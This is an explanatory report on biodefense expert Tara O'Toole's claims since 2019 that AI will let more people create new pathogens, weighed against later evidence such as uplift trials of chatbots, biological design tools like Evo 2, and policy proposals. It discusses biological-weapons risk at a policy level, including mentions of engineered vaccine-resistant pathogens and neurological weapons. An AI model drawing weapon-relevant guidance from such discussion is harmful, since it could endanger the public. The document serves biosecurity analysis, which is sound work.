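# Tara O'Toole on artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and biological threats

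## Who Tara O'Toole is, and the biology behind the argument

Tara O'Toole is an American physician who has spent much of her career on biodefense, which means preventing, detecting and containing disease outbreaks, especially deliberate ones. She ran science and technology at the US Department of Homeland Security from 2009 to 2013 and is now a senior fellow at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in start-ups for US national security agencies. Since 2019 she has argued, in testimony, public talks and papers, that artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up the reading, writing and editing of DNA, the molecule that carries an organism's inherited instructions. She expects these advances to bring very large gains in medicine, farming and industry, and also to let more people make new disease-causing organisms. She calls the whole change the "biorevolution".

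AI is a small part of these statements. O'Toole says more about vaccines, the organization of government and competition with China, and she mostly brings up AI when explaining why biology is moving so fast.

### From public health to In-Q-Tel

After training in internal medicine, O'Toole treated patients at community health centers in Baltimore in the 1980s. From 1993 to 1997 she was Assistant Secretary of Energy for Environment, Safety and Health. Her work at the Department of Energy included studies of the hazards in its stocks of toxic chemicals and fissile material, according to *Tara O'Toole*, a biography on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

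She began to specialize in biological threats in the next decade. She and the epidemiologist D.A. Henderson founded a biodefense center at Johns Hopkins University, and she later founded and led another at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. In those years she helped write two exercises, Dark Winter (2001) and Atlantic Storm (2005), which simulated a covert outbreak of a deadly contagious disease. Many experts praised the exercises for exposing how poorly the country had prepared, including a shortage of vaccine. Critics said they exaggerated the threat, and part of the dispute was over O'Toole's estimate that each early case would infect ten more people. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of spread, compared with 27 if each case infects three people. O'Toole told senators in 2009 that her figure came from the available data. Her later statements on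 AI can be questioned in the same way, because they also concern attacks without precedent and rest on assumptions about how easy the hard steps will become.

O'Toole was Under Secretary of Homeland Security for Science and Technology from November 2009 to September 2013. That is a little under four years, though O'Toole (2019), in *Testimony of Tara O'Toole, MD, MPH*, put it at five. She joined In-Q-Tel in 2014 as an executive vice president and became a senior fellow in August 2021. At In-Q-Tel she led B.Next, a biotechnology unit. *Tara O'Toole, M.D*, a 2020 witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes the unit's purpose as finding and speeding up technologies that could help detect and stop epidemics, natural or deliberate.

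In-Q-Tel exists because the government buys slowly. In *Synthetic Biology and National Security*, an online talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, O'Toole explained that a typical federal contract takes months or years to arrange, and a small company uses up its cash while it waits. Officials are also too busy to survey every young firm and judge which ones are sound, so In-Q-Tel does this for them and invests in start-ups whose products government agencies could use. The Washington Times describes it as essentially a venture capital firm under the purview of the CIA, with heavy investments in AI and biotechnology among other fields.

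O'Toole therefore works for an organization that invests in the kinds of technology she recommends. If the government spent more on biotechnology, as she advises, the companies In-Q-Tel backs could expect more customers. Ginkgo Bioworks, a synthetic biology company, paid for the CSIS series in which she spoke, and in her talk she quoted its chief executive, Jason Kelly, on the idea that biology is programmable. In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit with no shareholders, but people whose job is to find promising technology are likely to be optimistic about what it can do. This matters most for her forecasts and her advice to fund the field, and least for facts anyone can check, such as the price of reading a genome.

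### Four technologies

A strand of DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases and abbreviated A, C, G and T. Their order carries information, as the order of letters does in a sentence. Genes are stretches of DNA, and most of the well-understood ones hold instructions for making proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. An organism's full set of DNA is its genome. O'Toole likes to compare DNA to software, with four letters in place of ones and zeros. *The Biorevolution* (2023), her paper for In-Q-Tel, names four technologies that have made it possible to work with this code.

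DNA sequencing machines read the order of the letters in a sample of DNA. Scientists began sequencing DNA in the 1970s. The Human Genome Project, the public effort to read one human genome, took 13 years and cost more than $3 billion. By 2023, O'Toole wrote, the most powerful machines could do the job in under a day for less than $1,000. This comparison overstates the fall in price a little, because the project's budget also paid for inventing much of the technology, but the fall is still enormous. Some sequencers are now small enough to plug into the USB port of an ordinary computer, and a portable one can read a bacterial genome in less than an hour.

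DNA synthesis, or writing DNA, means building a strand with whatever order of letters the customer has chosen, with no natural strand to copy from. Most of this happens in central factories. A researcher places an order online and the DNA arrives by express delivery days or weeks later. Synthesis has lagged well behind sequencing. In 2019 O'Toole told senators that the tools to read, write and edit DNA were improving faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is a fair description of reading over the past few decades, but commercial services for writing gene-length strands have improved only modestly in ten years, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026). O'Toole was more careful in the CSIS talk a few months later, where she said that synthesis was slower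 and more expensive, particularly for long strands. Several companies are now trying to build DNA with enzymes, which could in time move the work out of the factories and into ordinary laboratories.

Gene editing changes DNA already in a living cell. Scientists can use CRISPR, the best-known tool, to remove, add or replace a gene and so change what the cell does. O'Toole stresses that CRISPR is fast, cheap and relatively easy to use. Editing suits small changes to an organism that already does most of what a scientist wants, whereas DNA synthesis can produce a sequence that no organism has ever carried.

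Large biological data sets are the fourth item on O'Toole's list, and the one that involves AI. Sequencing reveals the order of the letters in DNA but not what they do. A researcher who wants to know which genes raise the risk of diabetes can learn almost nothing from one patient's genome, because any two people differ at millions of positions and most of the differences are harmless. The researcher needs the genomes of many thousands of people, some with the disease and some without, along with what O'Toole calls metadata, the records of each person's traits and condition. The researcher then looks for differences that go along with the disease. Genes also act on one another, and the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins make about 200 million possible pairs.

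Nobody can search that much material by eye. Machine learning produces software that finds patterns in large numbers of examples, without a programmer spelling out each rule in advance. O'Toole has this use in mind when she calls AI integral to the field. In testimony for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Evolving Healthcare Ecosystem* (2020), she argued that because genomics works largely by comparison, whoever holds the biggest libraries of sequences has an advantage, but only with the AI expertise to make sense of them.

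### Synthetic biology and dual use

Synthetic biology, which O'Toole also calls engineered biology, uses these four technologies to give a living thing a new function. She traces it to the 1970s, when scientists inserted a foreign gene with the instructions for a hormone into bacteria, grew the bacteria and harvested the hormone. The work led to Genentech, arguably the first biotechnology company. Today a team might search genome data for genes that carry out the chemical steps it needs, order the DNA or edit it into yeast, grow the yeast, and sequence the result to check that the change was made. If the yeast makes too little of the product, the team alters the design and repeats the cycle, which bioengineers call "design, build, test, learn".

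Definitions of synthetic biology vary, and O'Toole joked in the CSIS talk that for years she had looked it up on Wikipedia and read that it had no accepted definition. She takes its essence to be the use of engineering methods, including computer-aided design and a growing catalogue of standard genetic parts that behave in fairly predictable ways. One of her examples in 2020 was the attempt to get yeast to produce opioids. In early 2024 the company Antheia reported that it had done something close to this at industrial scale. Each 116,000-liter batch of its engineered yeast made about a metric ton of an ingredient for the overdose drug Narcan, enough for roughly 100 million doses.

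The comparison with software holds only in part. A programmer can usually find out what each line of a program does, but the Stanford Emerging Technology Review points out that no natural cell is fully understood, and that even the simplest and most closely studied microbes need more than seventy genes whose function nobody knows. Engineering whole cells still depends on tinkering and testing, which takes expert staff and expensive laboratories. O'Toole herself described synthetic biology in 2020 as unfinished work with many challenges. But the phrase "life runs on code", which she used before the Senate, can leave the impression that someone who can write DNA also knows what sequence to write.

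Dual-use knowledge and tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. O'Toole thinks the term fits modern biotechnology particularly well. Scientists use its methods to repair faulty genes, make bacteria produce insulin and alter viruses to create vaccines. She told the Senate in 2019 that the same methods could also produce pathogens (disease-causing organisms or viruses) that do not occur in nature. Control is difficult because the useful applications spread the skills and equipment. A country that wants a large bioeconomy, the part of the economy that runs on biological processes and biotechnology, has to train many people in these methods.

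### What O'Toole means by AI

O'Toole made her earliest statements about AI and biological threats in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They cannot have been about whether a chatbot might help an amateur make a weapon, which is what readers today are likely to think of. Her May 2020 testimony does use the word "chatbots", in quotation marks, but it refers to phone apps in China that help people diagnose simple medical complaints.

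*AI and Biorisk*, an explainer by Batalis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes two kinds of AI that matter for biology. Modern chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of writing and produce text by predicting plausible sequences of words. A chatbot can explain a concept in plain language, find literature or draft a plan. Biological design tools work on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict how a molecule will behave or propose a new one. A chatbot helps a beginner, who lacks the vocabulary to search for information, much more than a scientist who already has it. Design tools are most useful to experts, who can choose the right one, set it up, judge its proposals and test them in a laboratory.

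In the fall of 2023, Batalis found that using these tools required both scientific knowledge and programming skill, so a novice was unlikely to get far with them. Batalis also saw that this could change if a chatbot could take a request in plain words, run the design tool and translate the results. Early attempts had succeeded at some of the individual steps. Three years later, that assessment is too old to show what a novice can do, but the distinction is still useful.

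Design tools have improved quickly since then. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives the example of Chai-2, an AI model that designs antibodies, the proteins that latch on to specific targets in the body. In July 2025, about 16 percent of its designs worked, compared with fewer than 1 percent of candidates in older laboratory screening. Another model, Evo 2, is built much like a large language model but trained on natural DNA instead of human writing, and it generates new DNA sequences. Some of the virus genomes it has produced were viable when researchers built and tested them. The bottleneck has shifted toward testing, because no one can confidently predict what an entirely new sequence will do just by looking at it.

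O'Toole uses "AI" to mean something much closer to these design tools than to chatbots, though broader than either. Her examples in the CSIS talk were drug discovery, reading X-rays, triage, personalized medicine and synthetic biology, and she claimed that AI would improve all the core biotechnologies. In 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were already widely used, she was still writing about machine learning on large genomic and clinical datasets. So a study that finds chatbots help novices a great deal, or not at all, is weaker evidence about her argument than it may seem. Her 2019 claim that AI will let many more actors create pathogens depends on better and cheaper tools for handling DNA, and on the growing number of people who know how to use them.

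### The statements

These are the main statements, in order where their dates are known:

- **November 20, 2019:** testimony on biological threats to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee.
- **April 2020:** the online talk at CSIS, in the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The second part of CSIS's *Synthetic Biology and National Security* (2020), a discussion with other speakers, followed on April 21.
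- **May 7, 2020:** testimony on Chinese health care and biotechnology to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.
- **July 2020:** a talk on the biorevolution and engineered weapons. Extracts appear in The Sociable's *Biorevolution may advance human longevity, but also enable biological attacks*, an article on a technology news site.
- **February 2023:** *The Biorevolution*, the 14-page paper for In-Q-Tel.
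- **March 7, 2024:** testimony on the bioeconomy to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, in which O'Toole (2024), in *Testimony of Tara O'Toole, MD, MPH*, returned to biological data and AI.
- **Undated, from O'Toole's time as a senior fellow:** Sewall and O'Toole's *The biorevolution is here, and the US better be prepared*, an op-ed in the Washington Examiner. Sarah Sewall, a former under secretary of state, was then an executive vice president at In-Q-Tel.

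## The 2019 Senate testimony: more people able to make new pathogens, and a biodefense to match

On November 20, 2019, O'Toole testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on emerging threats with two other physicians: Tom Inglesby, director of the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins, and Julie Gerberding, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The chairman, Joni Ernst, said the committee had not held a hearing on the subject for 20 years, according to the official transcript, *Biological Threats to United States National Security* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2020).

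O'Toole started from her comparison of DNA to software. The tools for reading, writing and editing this code keep getting better, and drug companies, farmers and chemical manufacturers want them, so more people will have them. Someone could use them to make a new pathogen that is unusually virulent, escapes diagnostic tests, or resists existing drugs and vaccines.

In one sentence of her written testimony, O'Toole wrote that as engineers apply AI to the sequencing, synthesis and editing of DNA, the deliberate creation of new pathogens "will be within reach of many more actors". No enforceable treaty prevents this, and rival states are growing stronger. She concluded that the United States needed a fundamental shift in its biodefense strategy.

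Ernst asked what AI would do for both the offensive and the defensive uses of biotechnology. O'Toole answered with examples from research. She said machine learning was already speeding up drug discovery and would have its largest near-term effect on genomics and synthetic biology, where it could work through a huge number of possibilities faster and more accurately. She expected the results to be mostly beneficial. She gave no example of an attacker using AI, and did not say which stage of making a weapon it would make easier, or for whom.

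At other moments in the hearing, she went further than her written testimony. When Gerberding said that mother nature was the best terrorist of all, O'Toole replied that this was no longer true, because the capacity to build powerful new weapons "has been unleashed, and it is widely accessible". Her written testimony had described this as a future development. She also said that every country in the world could already deliver a devastating biological weapon. Inglesby nearly agreed, saying that any country with some industry and basic science would succeed if it tried. But if states can already do this, AI cannot give the ability to many more of them. The "many more actors" would have to be small groups and individuals, and the hard steps matter most for them.

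O'Toole was right about enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons but has no inspectors to check that its members comply. Inglesby acknowledged that countries had cheated but still urged senators to support the treaty. It makes a pariah of any country caught with such weapons, and because no government admits to a program, there is no open arms race. But a treaty between governments was never likely to restrain small groups, even with inspectors.

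### A worry older than the AI

O'Toole had been making most of this argument for years. According to a 2016 article in the magazine The American Interest, she told a House hearing on April 6, 2006, that a "bioscientific revolution" would make biological weapons "even more deadly and increasingly easy" to build and use. She was a witness for her Pittsburgh center at that hearing, the Energy and Commerce Committee's *Project BioShield Reauthorization Issues* (2006). In 2011, as Under Secretary, she told another Senate committee that the weapons would become more potent and more accessible, the news site ExecutiveGov reported. Her evidence then was the falling cost of decoding a genome.

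Chyba and Greninger made a similar argument before AI entered the debate. Comparing biological with nuclear proliferation, they argued that biotechnology would spread almost unstoppably because its medical and economic benefits are so great, whereas no group could enrich uranium without a state behind it. They expected the spread of biotechnology to steadily reduce the skill needed to enhance or create a dangerous pathogen.

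O'Toole's argument does not depend on AI, since cheaper tools and a larger trained workforce would allow more people to make new pathogens anyway. In 2019 she added that AI would speed this up, and she was early to say so. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote in a biosecurity workshop summary that the meeting of AI and biology had been a "boutique issue" only two years before and was now "center stage" (CGSR 2026).

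### The comparison with nuclear weapons

To show how much damage biological weapons could do, O'Toole pointed to the secret American program that ended in 1969. Its designers meant the weapons to be strategic, like nuclear weapons. She testified that the United States had tested them in every condition short of real conflict and had shown, with 1960s technology, that they matched nuclear weapons in lethality and in the area they could cover.

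She cited no test records. Her claim about area is easier to accept than her claim about lethality, since a field trial can measure how far a cloud of particles drifts. The number of people who would die in a city has to be calculated using assumptions about weather, exposure and medical care, because no trial can measure it.

Other writers have made the comparison more cautiously, with conditions that O'Toole left out. The Heritage Foundation's *Hearing on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Prevention and Preparedness Act*, testimony from 2010, describes an "effectively dispersed" biological weapon as at least as lethal as an improvised nuclear device, a crude bomb that terrorists might build and far smaller than a strategic warhead. *Countering Bioterrorism* (2007), from the defense think tank CSBA, says biological weapons can cause massive casualties as nuclear ones do, but "under the right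 circumstances".

The comparison also gives little support to her claim about new actors. The Cold War program had the money, staff and test ranges of a superpower. It shows that a state can build terrible weapons without AI or gene editing, but it isn't evidence of whether a small group could build them using those tools.

### What AI makes easier, and for whom

Turning an idea into a weapon requires planning, design, construction, testing, production and delivery. AI could transform one of these steps without making the others easier.

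The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is the most detailed assessment of what biological design tools can do. It found that they could already design simple molecules such as proteins, and that someone could misuse them to redesign a toxin. Modifying an existing pathogen to make it more dangerous was much harder. Traits like virulence and transmissibility depend on many genes acting together and on the host, and a model can learn to predict them only from data that link sequences to behavior, which are scarce. For example, scientists had deposited more than 15 million sequences of the COVID-19 virus but had measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. The tools could not design a new virus from scratch.

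Gene therapy shows how much trial and error remains even with good data. Researchers use harmless viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, and they have unusually rich records of which versions reach which cells. They still cannot expect a single AI-generated design to work, so they use AI to generate a large library of designs, test them, and narrow them down over several rounds.

Part of this assessment is already out of date. The committee listed developments that would raise its concern, including AI design of fully replicating infectious agents, and Evo 2 has since produced working virus genomes. Those viruses infect bacteria, and making a working virus is much easier than predicting how a new pathogen would spread among people, but the committee had judged the design of any virus to be beyond AI's abilities. Its point about physical work has held up better. Someone still has to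 build, test and produce whatever the software proposes, and a better design model does not remove that bottleneck. Automated laboratories might remove it, which is why the committee listed them too.

The committee left out general chatbots, the tools most likely to help a beginner. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel that advises on national policy, describes controlled trials of "uplift". Uplift is how much an AI system measurably increases a person's ability to cause biological harm. In these trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had access to a leading model. The Commission doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the gain. Writing a plan is also the part of the task furthest from laboratory work, but the result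 is still important because planning is where a beginner first gets stuck.

There is less evidence on hands-on work. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 50 experts from universities, companies and government, and it summarized their discussion in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). According to that summary, chatbots may lower the barrier for less skilled people by helping them plan and troubleshoot, while design tools may raise the ceiling on what skilled people can attempt. Some participants doubted that anyone could yet say how large either effect was. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down, and experiments give different results when different people run them.

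One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and had tested models created in 2022. A finding that chatbots gave little practical help in those years is therefore almost no evidence about the models of late 2026. The roundtable warned against overconfidence in either direction, since an impressive chatbot answer may never lead to a laboratory result, and current bottlenecks may not last.

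Other experts have fewer doubts. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 Harvard report, concludes that capabilities once limited to state programs are increasingly available to new actors. It attributes this to AI help with biological knowledge, AI-enabled design, cheaper DNA synthesis and sequencing, and automated laboratories. The conclusion is very close to what O'Toole told the Senate seven years earlier, with the causes spelled out.

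Her prediction looks stronger in 2026 than it did in 2019, though partly for a reason she did not give. She expected AI to enable more people to make new pathogens by improving the sequencing, synthesis and editing of DNA. The tools closest to that description mainly help experts, and the best evidence that AI helps newcomers comes from general chatbots.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics have a good argument that does not depend on the weaknesses of any particular AI model. A biological attack requires someone who wants to use a weapon, can make it in quantity and can deliver it. The National Academies committee found that the fundamental problems of producing and delivering biological weapons had not changed in recent years. Motive, which AI does nothing to change, may be even rarer than the ability to make and deliver a weapon. CSBA argued in 2007 that some writers had overstated how easily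 terrorists could get and use such weapons, and that many groups, perhaps including most of the largest and most capable, might not want to cause mass casualties by any means.

*America the Beautiful's Germ Warfare Rash*, an article in The Humanist, quotes the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, who wrote in 2005 that the risk from terrorists had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" and blamed an "edifice of institutes, programs, conferences, and publicists". O'Toole had founded two such institutes. She told Congress in 2006 that biological weapons were getting easier to build, and in the twenty years since, no publicly known attack has used an engineered pathogen.

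That record should lower estimates of how likely an attack is in a given year. But it doesn't follow that the danger is small, because one success could be catastrophic and the tools of 2006 are a poor guide to those of 2026. CSBA itself thought it prudent to plan as if some group would eventually acquire the means and the will to attack. Inglesby made a more modest version of O'Toole's claim at the hearing, writing that small groups of talented people could do great damage "if they had training, time and resources". AI may provide some of the training and save some of the time, but it helps much less with materials and equipment.

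### Faults in the 2018 strategy

O'Toole was far more specific about defense, which took up much of her testimony. She began with the White House's 2018 National Biodefense Strategy, which she called a detailed and coherent account of what the country needed to handle natural epidemics. But she thought it did not reflect the urgency of preparing for a covert attack, which could be far more devastating than the worst natural outbreak. It included no way to track what fast-moving biotechnologies made possible. It set no priorities, gave agencies responsibilities without matching authority, and came with no new money. She considered the critical gap to be the lack of an ambitious plan to develop new biodefense technology.

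Inglesby viewed the same strategy more favorably in his testimony. He called it forward progress because it was the first American strategy to deal with natural, accidental and deliberate threats together, including threats from states and terrorists. He worried that its breadth would make it hard to tell whether anyone was carrying it out. The strategy did cover deliberate attacks, so O'Toole's first complaint is about its emphasis.

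The complaint about money is easier to check, and Inglesby's numbers fit it. The president's 2020 budget included $300 million for biodefense in the Defense Department's chemical and biological defense program, down from $560 million in 2014. O'Toole praised the biotechnology office at DARPA, the department's agency for ambitious research, and said the office had recently grown. It still had fewer than 50 people, and Inglesby warned that the administration had proposed cutting its budget to a third of the previous year's.

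### Defenses against an unknown pathogen

O'Toole called the United States' emergency stockpiles of vaccines and drugs expensive and inevitably inadequate. A stockpile can hold remedies only for diseases that planners expect, and she thought it very unlikely that intelligence agencies would learn in advance which weapon an attacker had chosen. An engineered pathogen might also resist the stored drugs. The biologist Roger Brent had already told a House subcommittee in 2005 that fixed defenses were insufficient because altered weapons could get around them, according to UPI's *Congress Warned Of New Bio-Terror Threats* (2005).

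O'Toole wanted the country to be able to design and manufacture medical countermeasures after an outbreak had begun, fast enough and in large enough amounts to change its course. Her examples included a vaccine made on demand and a diagnostic test that people could use at home, like a pregnancy test, to learn at once who was infected. When senators discussed sending troops and special medical units into epidemics abroad, she supported training such units but said that they could not keep up with an epidemic without better technology. She made a similar case for farm animals, where a cheap test beside the pen could spare a farmer from killing every pig within a certain distance of a sick one.

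COVID-19 tested this idea within months. The first messenger-RNA vaccines went from a published virus genome to emergency authorization in less than a year, far faster than the traditional methods O'Toole had criticized. By then the disease had killed more than a million people. Fast design also does not remove the need to stockpile supplies such as needles. O'Toole herself repeated an estimate that vaccinating every American in the 2009 flu pandemic would have taken four years' supply of them.

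The rest of her program dealt with outbreak data and technical expertise. To know where a disease is and how it is spreading, officials need to collect, clean and analyze data during the epidemic. In *Building an Effective Defense Against Biological Threats*, a paper for In-Q-Tel, O'Toole likewise proposed combining new biotechnologies with digital communications and analytical tools to improve how the country detects and manages epidemics. The government would need more staff who understood genomics, proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins), computer science and AI, skills she described as in short supply. She suggested making one of the national laboratories responsible for the basic biotechnologies, especially the analysis of large biological data sets.

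O'Toole wanted the Defense Department to lead on much of this. Its research had produced the key diagnostic test, vaccine and therapy for the 2014 epidemic in West Africa, but it lacked the staff and organization for the larger job. She proposed a review of its programs, with more coordination, more tolerance of risk and better ways of contracting with small companies. In-Q-Tel exists to solve the same contracting problem. Asked how ready the department was to use AI in biodefense, she said, "I do not think they have thought about it yet." Ernst said she would probably agree.

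### What others took up

Several of these ideas soon appeared in the work of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The Commission (2021) set out a program of technology priorities and gave special thanks to O'Toole, among others, for advice, so the resemblance is not independent support for her views. Its follow-up (2022) called for rapid tests at the point of use, a national public health data system and a center to track and forecast pathogens. The Commission made AI the sixteenth priority only in July 2026, when it asked for investment in AI-assisted disease surveillance, diagnostics and the discovery of countermeasures.

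The Defense Department is now working on AI for biodefense. The Federation of American Scientists describes a department project that uses AI to detect and characterize biological threats earlier. *The Shield and The Spear*, an article from the military's media service, DVIDS, reports that a defense science office is using AI to speed up the development of countermeasures and is testing equipment that lets medical units in the field produce their own diagnostic tests. This is close to what O'Toole asked for in 2019. However, the article is the program's own account, and trials in military exercises do not show that the tests would work at the scale of a national epidemic.

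Progress on civilian defenses looks slower. rebuilding.tech's policy proposal, *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, argues that artificial limits on how the federal countermeasures system can use some of its resources prevent it from responding flexibly to new threats. The CDC has announced a detection system called Biothreat Radar, and Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, proposes spending up to $100 million a year to build it around metagenomic sequencing. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it would suit unknown pathogens well because nobody has to choose a target first. The Belfer Center judges outbreak detection still too reactive, with health systems often noticing a threat only after it has begun to spread.

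*Deterrence by Resilience* is the 2026 proposal closest to O'Toole's program. It recommends nationwide biological monitoring, vaccine platforms that developers can adapt to new viruses, and a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. The reserve is modeled on the arrangement by which airlines lend the military their planes. The proposal also calls for a public-private institute to bring together AI, biological data and national security work, much as O'Toole wanted a national laboratory to do.

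The biggest difference is in prevention. The Belfer Center wants the government to require safety tests of high-risk AI systems before release, control access to sensitive biological data, and make DNA suppliers check their orders and customers. O'Toole asked the Senate for none of this. She called the spread of these technologies unavoidable and focused on limiting the harm after someone misused them.

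## The 2020 talks: AI makes every core biotechnology faster, cheaper and more accurate

O'Toole made her fullest public statement about AI on April 14, 2020, five months after the Senate hearing, in her online talk for CSIS. The statement is fewer than a hundred words long. After introducing DNA sequencing, DNA synthesis, CRISPR and synthetic biology, she said AI would "fundamentally improve the accuracy and the speed and decrease the cost" of all these core technologies. She added that this was already happening and that it was very important for her audience to understand it.

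AI was not a regular theme of hers that spring. In early February she gave a long interview to the podcast ideaXme, and during it she learned that the government was clearing the way for emergency use of coronavirus tests. Pastor's list of the topics they covered, in *Dr Tara O'Toole*, includes do-it-yourself biology and new uses for existing drugs, but not AI.

### How AI could speed up biology

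Most of O'Toole's examples in the CSIS talk are medical uses of AI, such as drug discovery, reading X-rays and personalized medicine. Software that reads X-rays doesn't make DNA cheaper to read or write. Only her synthetic biology example bears directly on the claim, but she gave no figures or details for it, and in 2020 the claim was mostly a forecast.

The forecast was reasonable for some of the technologies. Some sequencing machines pull a DNA strand through a tiny pore and record changes in an electric current, which a neural network translates into letters. A better network makes fewer mistakes with the same machine. Software can also help predict where a gene-editing tool might cut the wrong stretch of DNA.

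In synthetic biology, AI mainly helps with the design stage of the "design, build, test, learn" cycle. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team needs eight ten-week rounds to get a yeast strain working and spends two weeks of each round on design. If AI made design instantaneous, the project would take 64 weeks instead of 80, but if it improved the designs enough to halve the number of rounds, the project would take 40. Accuracy matters more than speed because a good prediction saves a round of laboratory work, which is the slow and expensive part.

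The best evidence for O'Toole's claim came after she made it. Rozo (2025) told a House Armed Services subcommittee that AI models were predicting protein structures and designing drugs, work that would have taken "hundreds of millions of researcher-years" by conventional methods. The figure presumably comes from the roughly 200 million structures that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted by 2022, since a single structure could take a researcher years in the laboratory. Laboratories would never have determined all of those structures, and they have checked only a small share of the predictions. But a biologist can now look up a plausible structure for almost any known protein in seconds.

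Some of the bacteria-infecting viruses that scientists have built from AI designs even outperformed existing ones, according to the podcaster Wiblin.

The idea that AI and biotechnology advance together now has official backing. *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?*, part of the final report of NSCEB, a commission that advises Congress, predicts "tremendous strength and prosperity" for countries that master the combination. This support is not quite independent of O'Toole, because Rozo, the commission's vice chair, has also been a vice president at In-Q-Tel.

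### The price of reading a genome

DNA sequencing has improved the most of these technologies. *The Biorevolution* gives a price of more than $3 billion for the first human genome and under $1,000 for one in 2023. That is a drop by a factor of about three million, or roughly 21 halvings. The Human Genome Project finished in 2003, so the price halved about every 11 months over 20 years. If it had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law, a genome would have cost about $3 million in 2023.

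The comparison exaggerates the fall in sequencing costs, because the $3 billion also paid for maps of the chromosomes, the genomes of several laboratory organisms and studies of the ethics. The project's scientists also had to assemble a human genome without a reference, whereas a laboratory today usually aligns its DNA fragments to a finished one.

Correcting for this slows the pace only moderately. If reading the genome had used only a tenth of the budget, the price would still have halved 18 times, about once every 13 months. At a hundredth, it would have halved about once every 16 months. Even on that harsh assumption, sequencing improved much faster than Moore's law.

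But most of this fall had little to do with AI. The steepest part began around 2007, several years before modern machine learning took off, when new machines started reading millions of DNA fragments at once. Piecing the fragments together took a lot of computing, but conventional software did most of it. The genome price shows how quickly a core biotechnology can get cheaper even without much help from AI.

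Writing DNA, which O'Toole acknowledged was lagging, may not follow the same curve. One reason is that reading errors are easier to correct. A machine can read the same stretch of DNA thirty times, and software can take the most common answer at each position. A writing mistake stays in the strand. If each added letter were correct 99.5 percent of the time, about 37 percent of strands 200 letters long would be perfect, but fewer than 1 percent of strands 1,000 letters long would be.

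AI can help a scientist decide which DNA sequence to make, but it has done much less to improve the chemistry of making it. O'Toole's claim about "all" the core technologies was too sweeping, because it fits sequencing and design well but synthesis only loosely.

### Vaccines to order, and much else

O'Toole spent more of the CSIS talk on the uses of synthetic biology. She thought COVID-19 had proved her case for making supplies to order instead of relying on stockpiles. Ron Weiss, a synthetic biologist, had predicted in 2014 that using RNA to deliver new instructions into cells would be a turning point for the field. (RNA is a close relative of DNA, and one form of it carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins.) O'Toole pointed out that Moderna's experimental vaccine would test this prediction. The vaccine worked, but it was a success for synthetic biology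 much more than for AI, since researchers had worked out an important part of the design years earlier while studying related viruses.

She was partly right about diagnostic tests. She said the technology for rapid tests already existed and that a market failure explained their absence. Within two years, after heavy government spending on home tests, Americans were using them in huge numbers, which supports her explanation. But she also said such tests depended on synthetic biology, particularly CRISPR, whereas most of the home tests used antibodies to detect a viral protein, much as a pregnancy test detects a hormone.

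Her other forecasts covered a lot of ground:

- **Chemicals:** biological processes already made 20 percent of industrial chemicals, by her figure, and did so more cheaply and consistently than the usual methods.
- **Food:** crops that withstand pests and drought would help feed billions of people on less farmland.
- **Materials:** spider silk had already inspired new fabrics, and she suspected that armed forces would want such materials once they woke up to them.
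- **Medicine:** gene therapies for cancer and inherited disease were in trials, and researchers were trying to create organs for transplant.
- **Human enhancement:** people would eventually try to increase strength, speed and "maybe even intelligence", sooner than most expected.

O'Toole acknowledged that biofuels, once a very popular goal, had lost ground because of "economic realities", but she predicted they would return. A company can use AI to design a better microbe, but it still has to feed the microbe, run the tanks and compete with oil. Cheaper design helps most with products such as drugs, which are valuable and made in small quantities.

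Ginkgo Bioworks, the talk's sponsor, engineers organisms for other companies. It went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $15 billion and lost more than nine-tenths of its value over the next three years. Its decline shows that better tools for engineering biology don't automatically make a good business, though one company's troubles don't refute O'Toole's forecast, which was about decades.

O'Toole wanted the government to choose one or two big projects, like the moon landing, and pursue them with private companies, partly because the projects would reveal what synthetic biology could not do. She expected industry based on biology to replace existing industry rather than evolve gradually from it, just as nobody, she said, had adapted steam engines into jet fighters.

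### Weapons that do not rely on infection

In the CSIS talk, O'Toole repeated her comparison with nuclear weapons and said that engineered biological weapons were "certainly feasible". She also said that the threat went beyond infectious disease and that a weapon could target "different parts of human functioning".

She gave examples that July in a talk to the Baltimore Council on Foreign Affairs. According to extracts in The Sociable, she said that people could now engineer biological weapons, including organisms that resist vaccines or antibiotics, and combine diseases in ways that make them hard to diagnose or treat. She also said that scientists were learning to manipulate how the brain works, and that a weapon that made "everybody go to sleep or feel extremely anxious" was "not out of the question".

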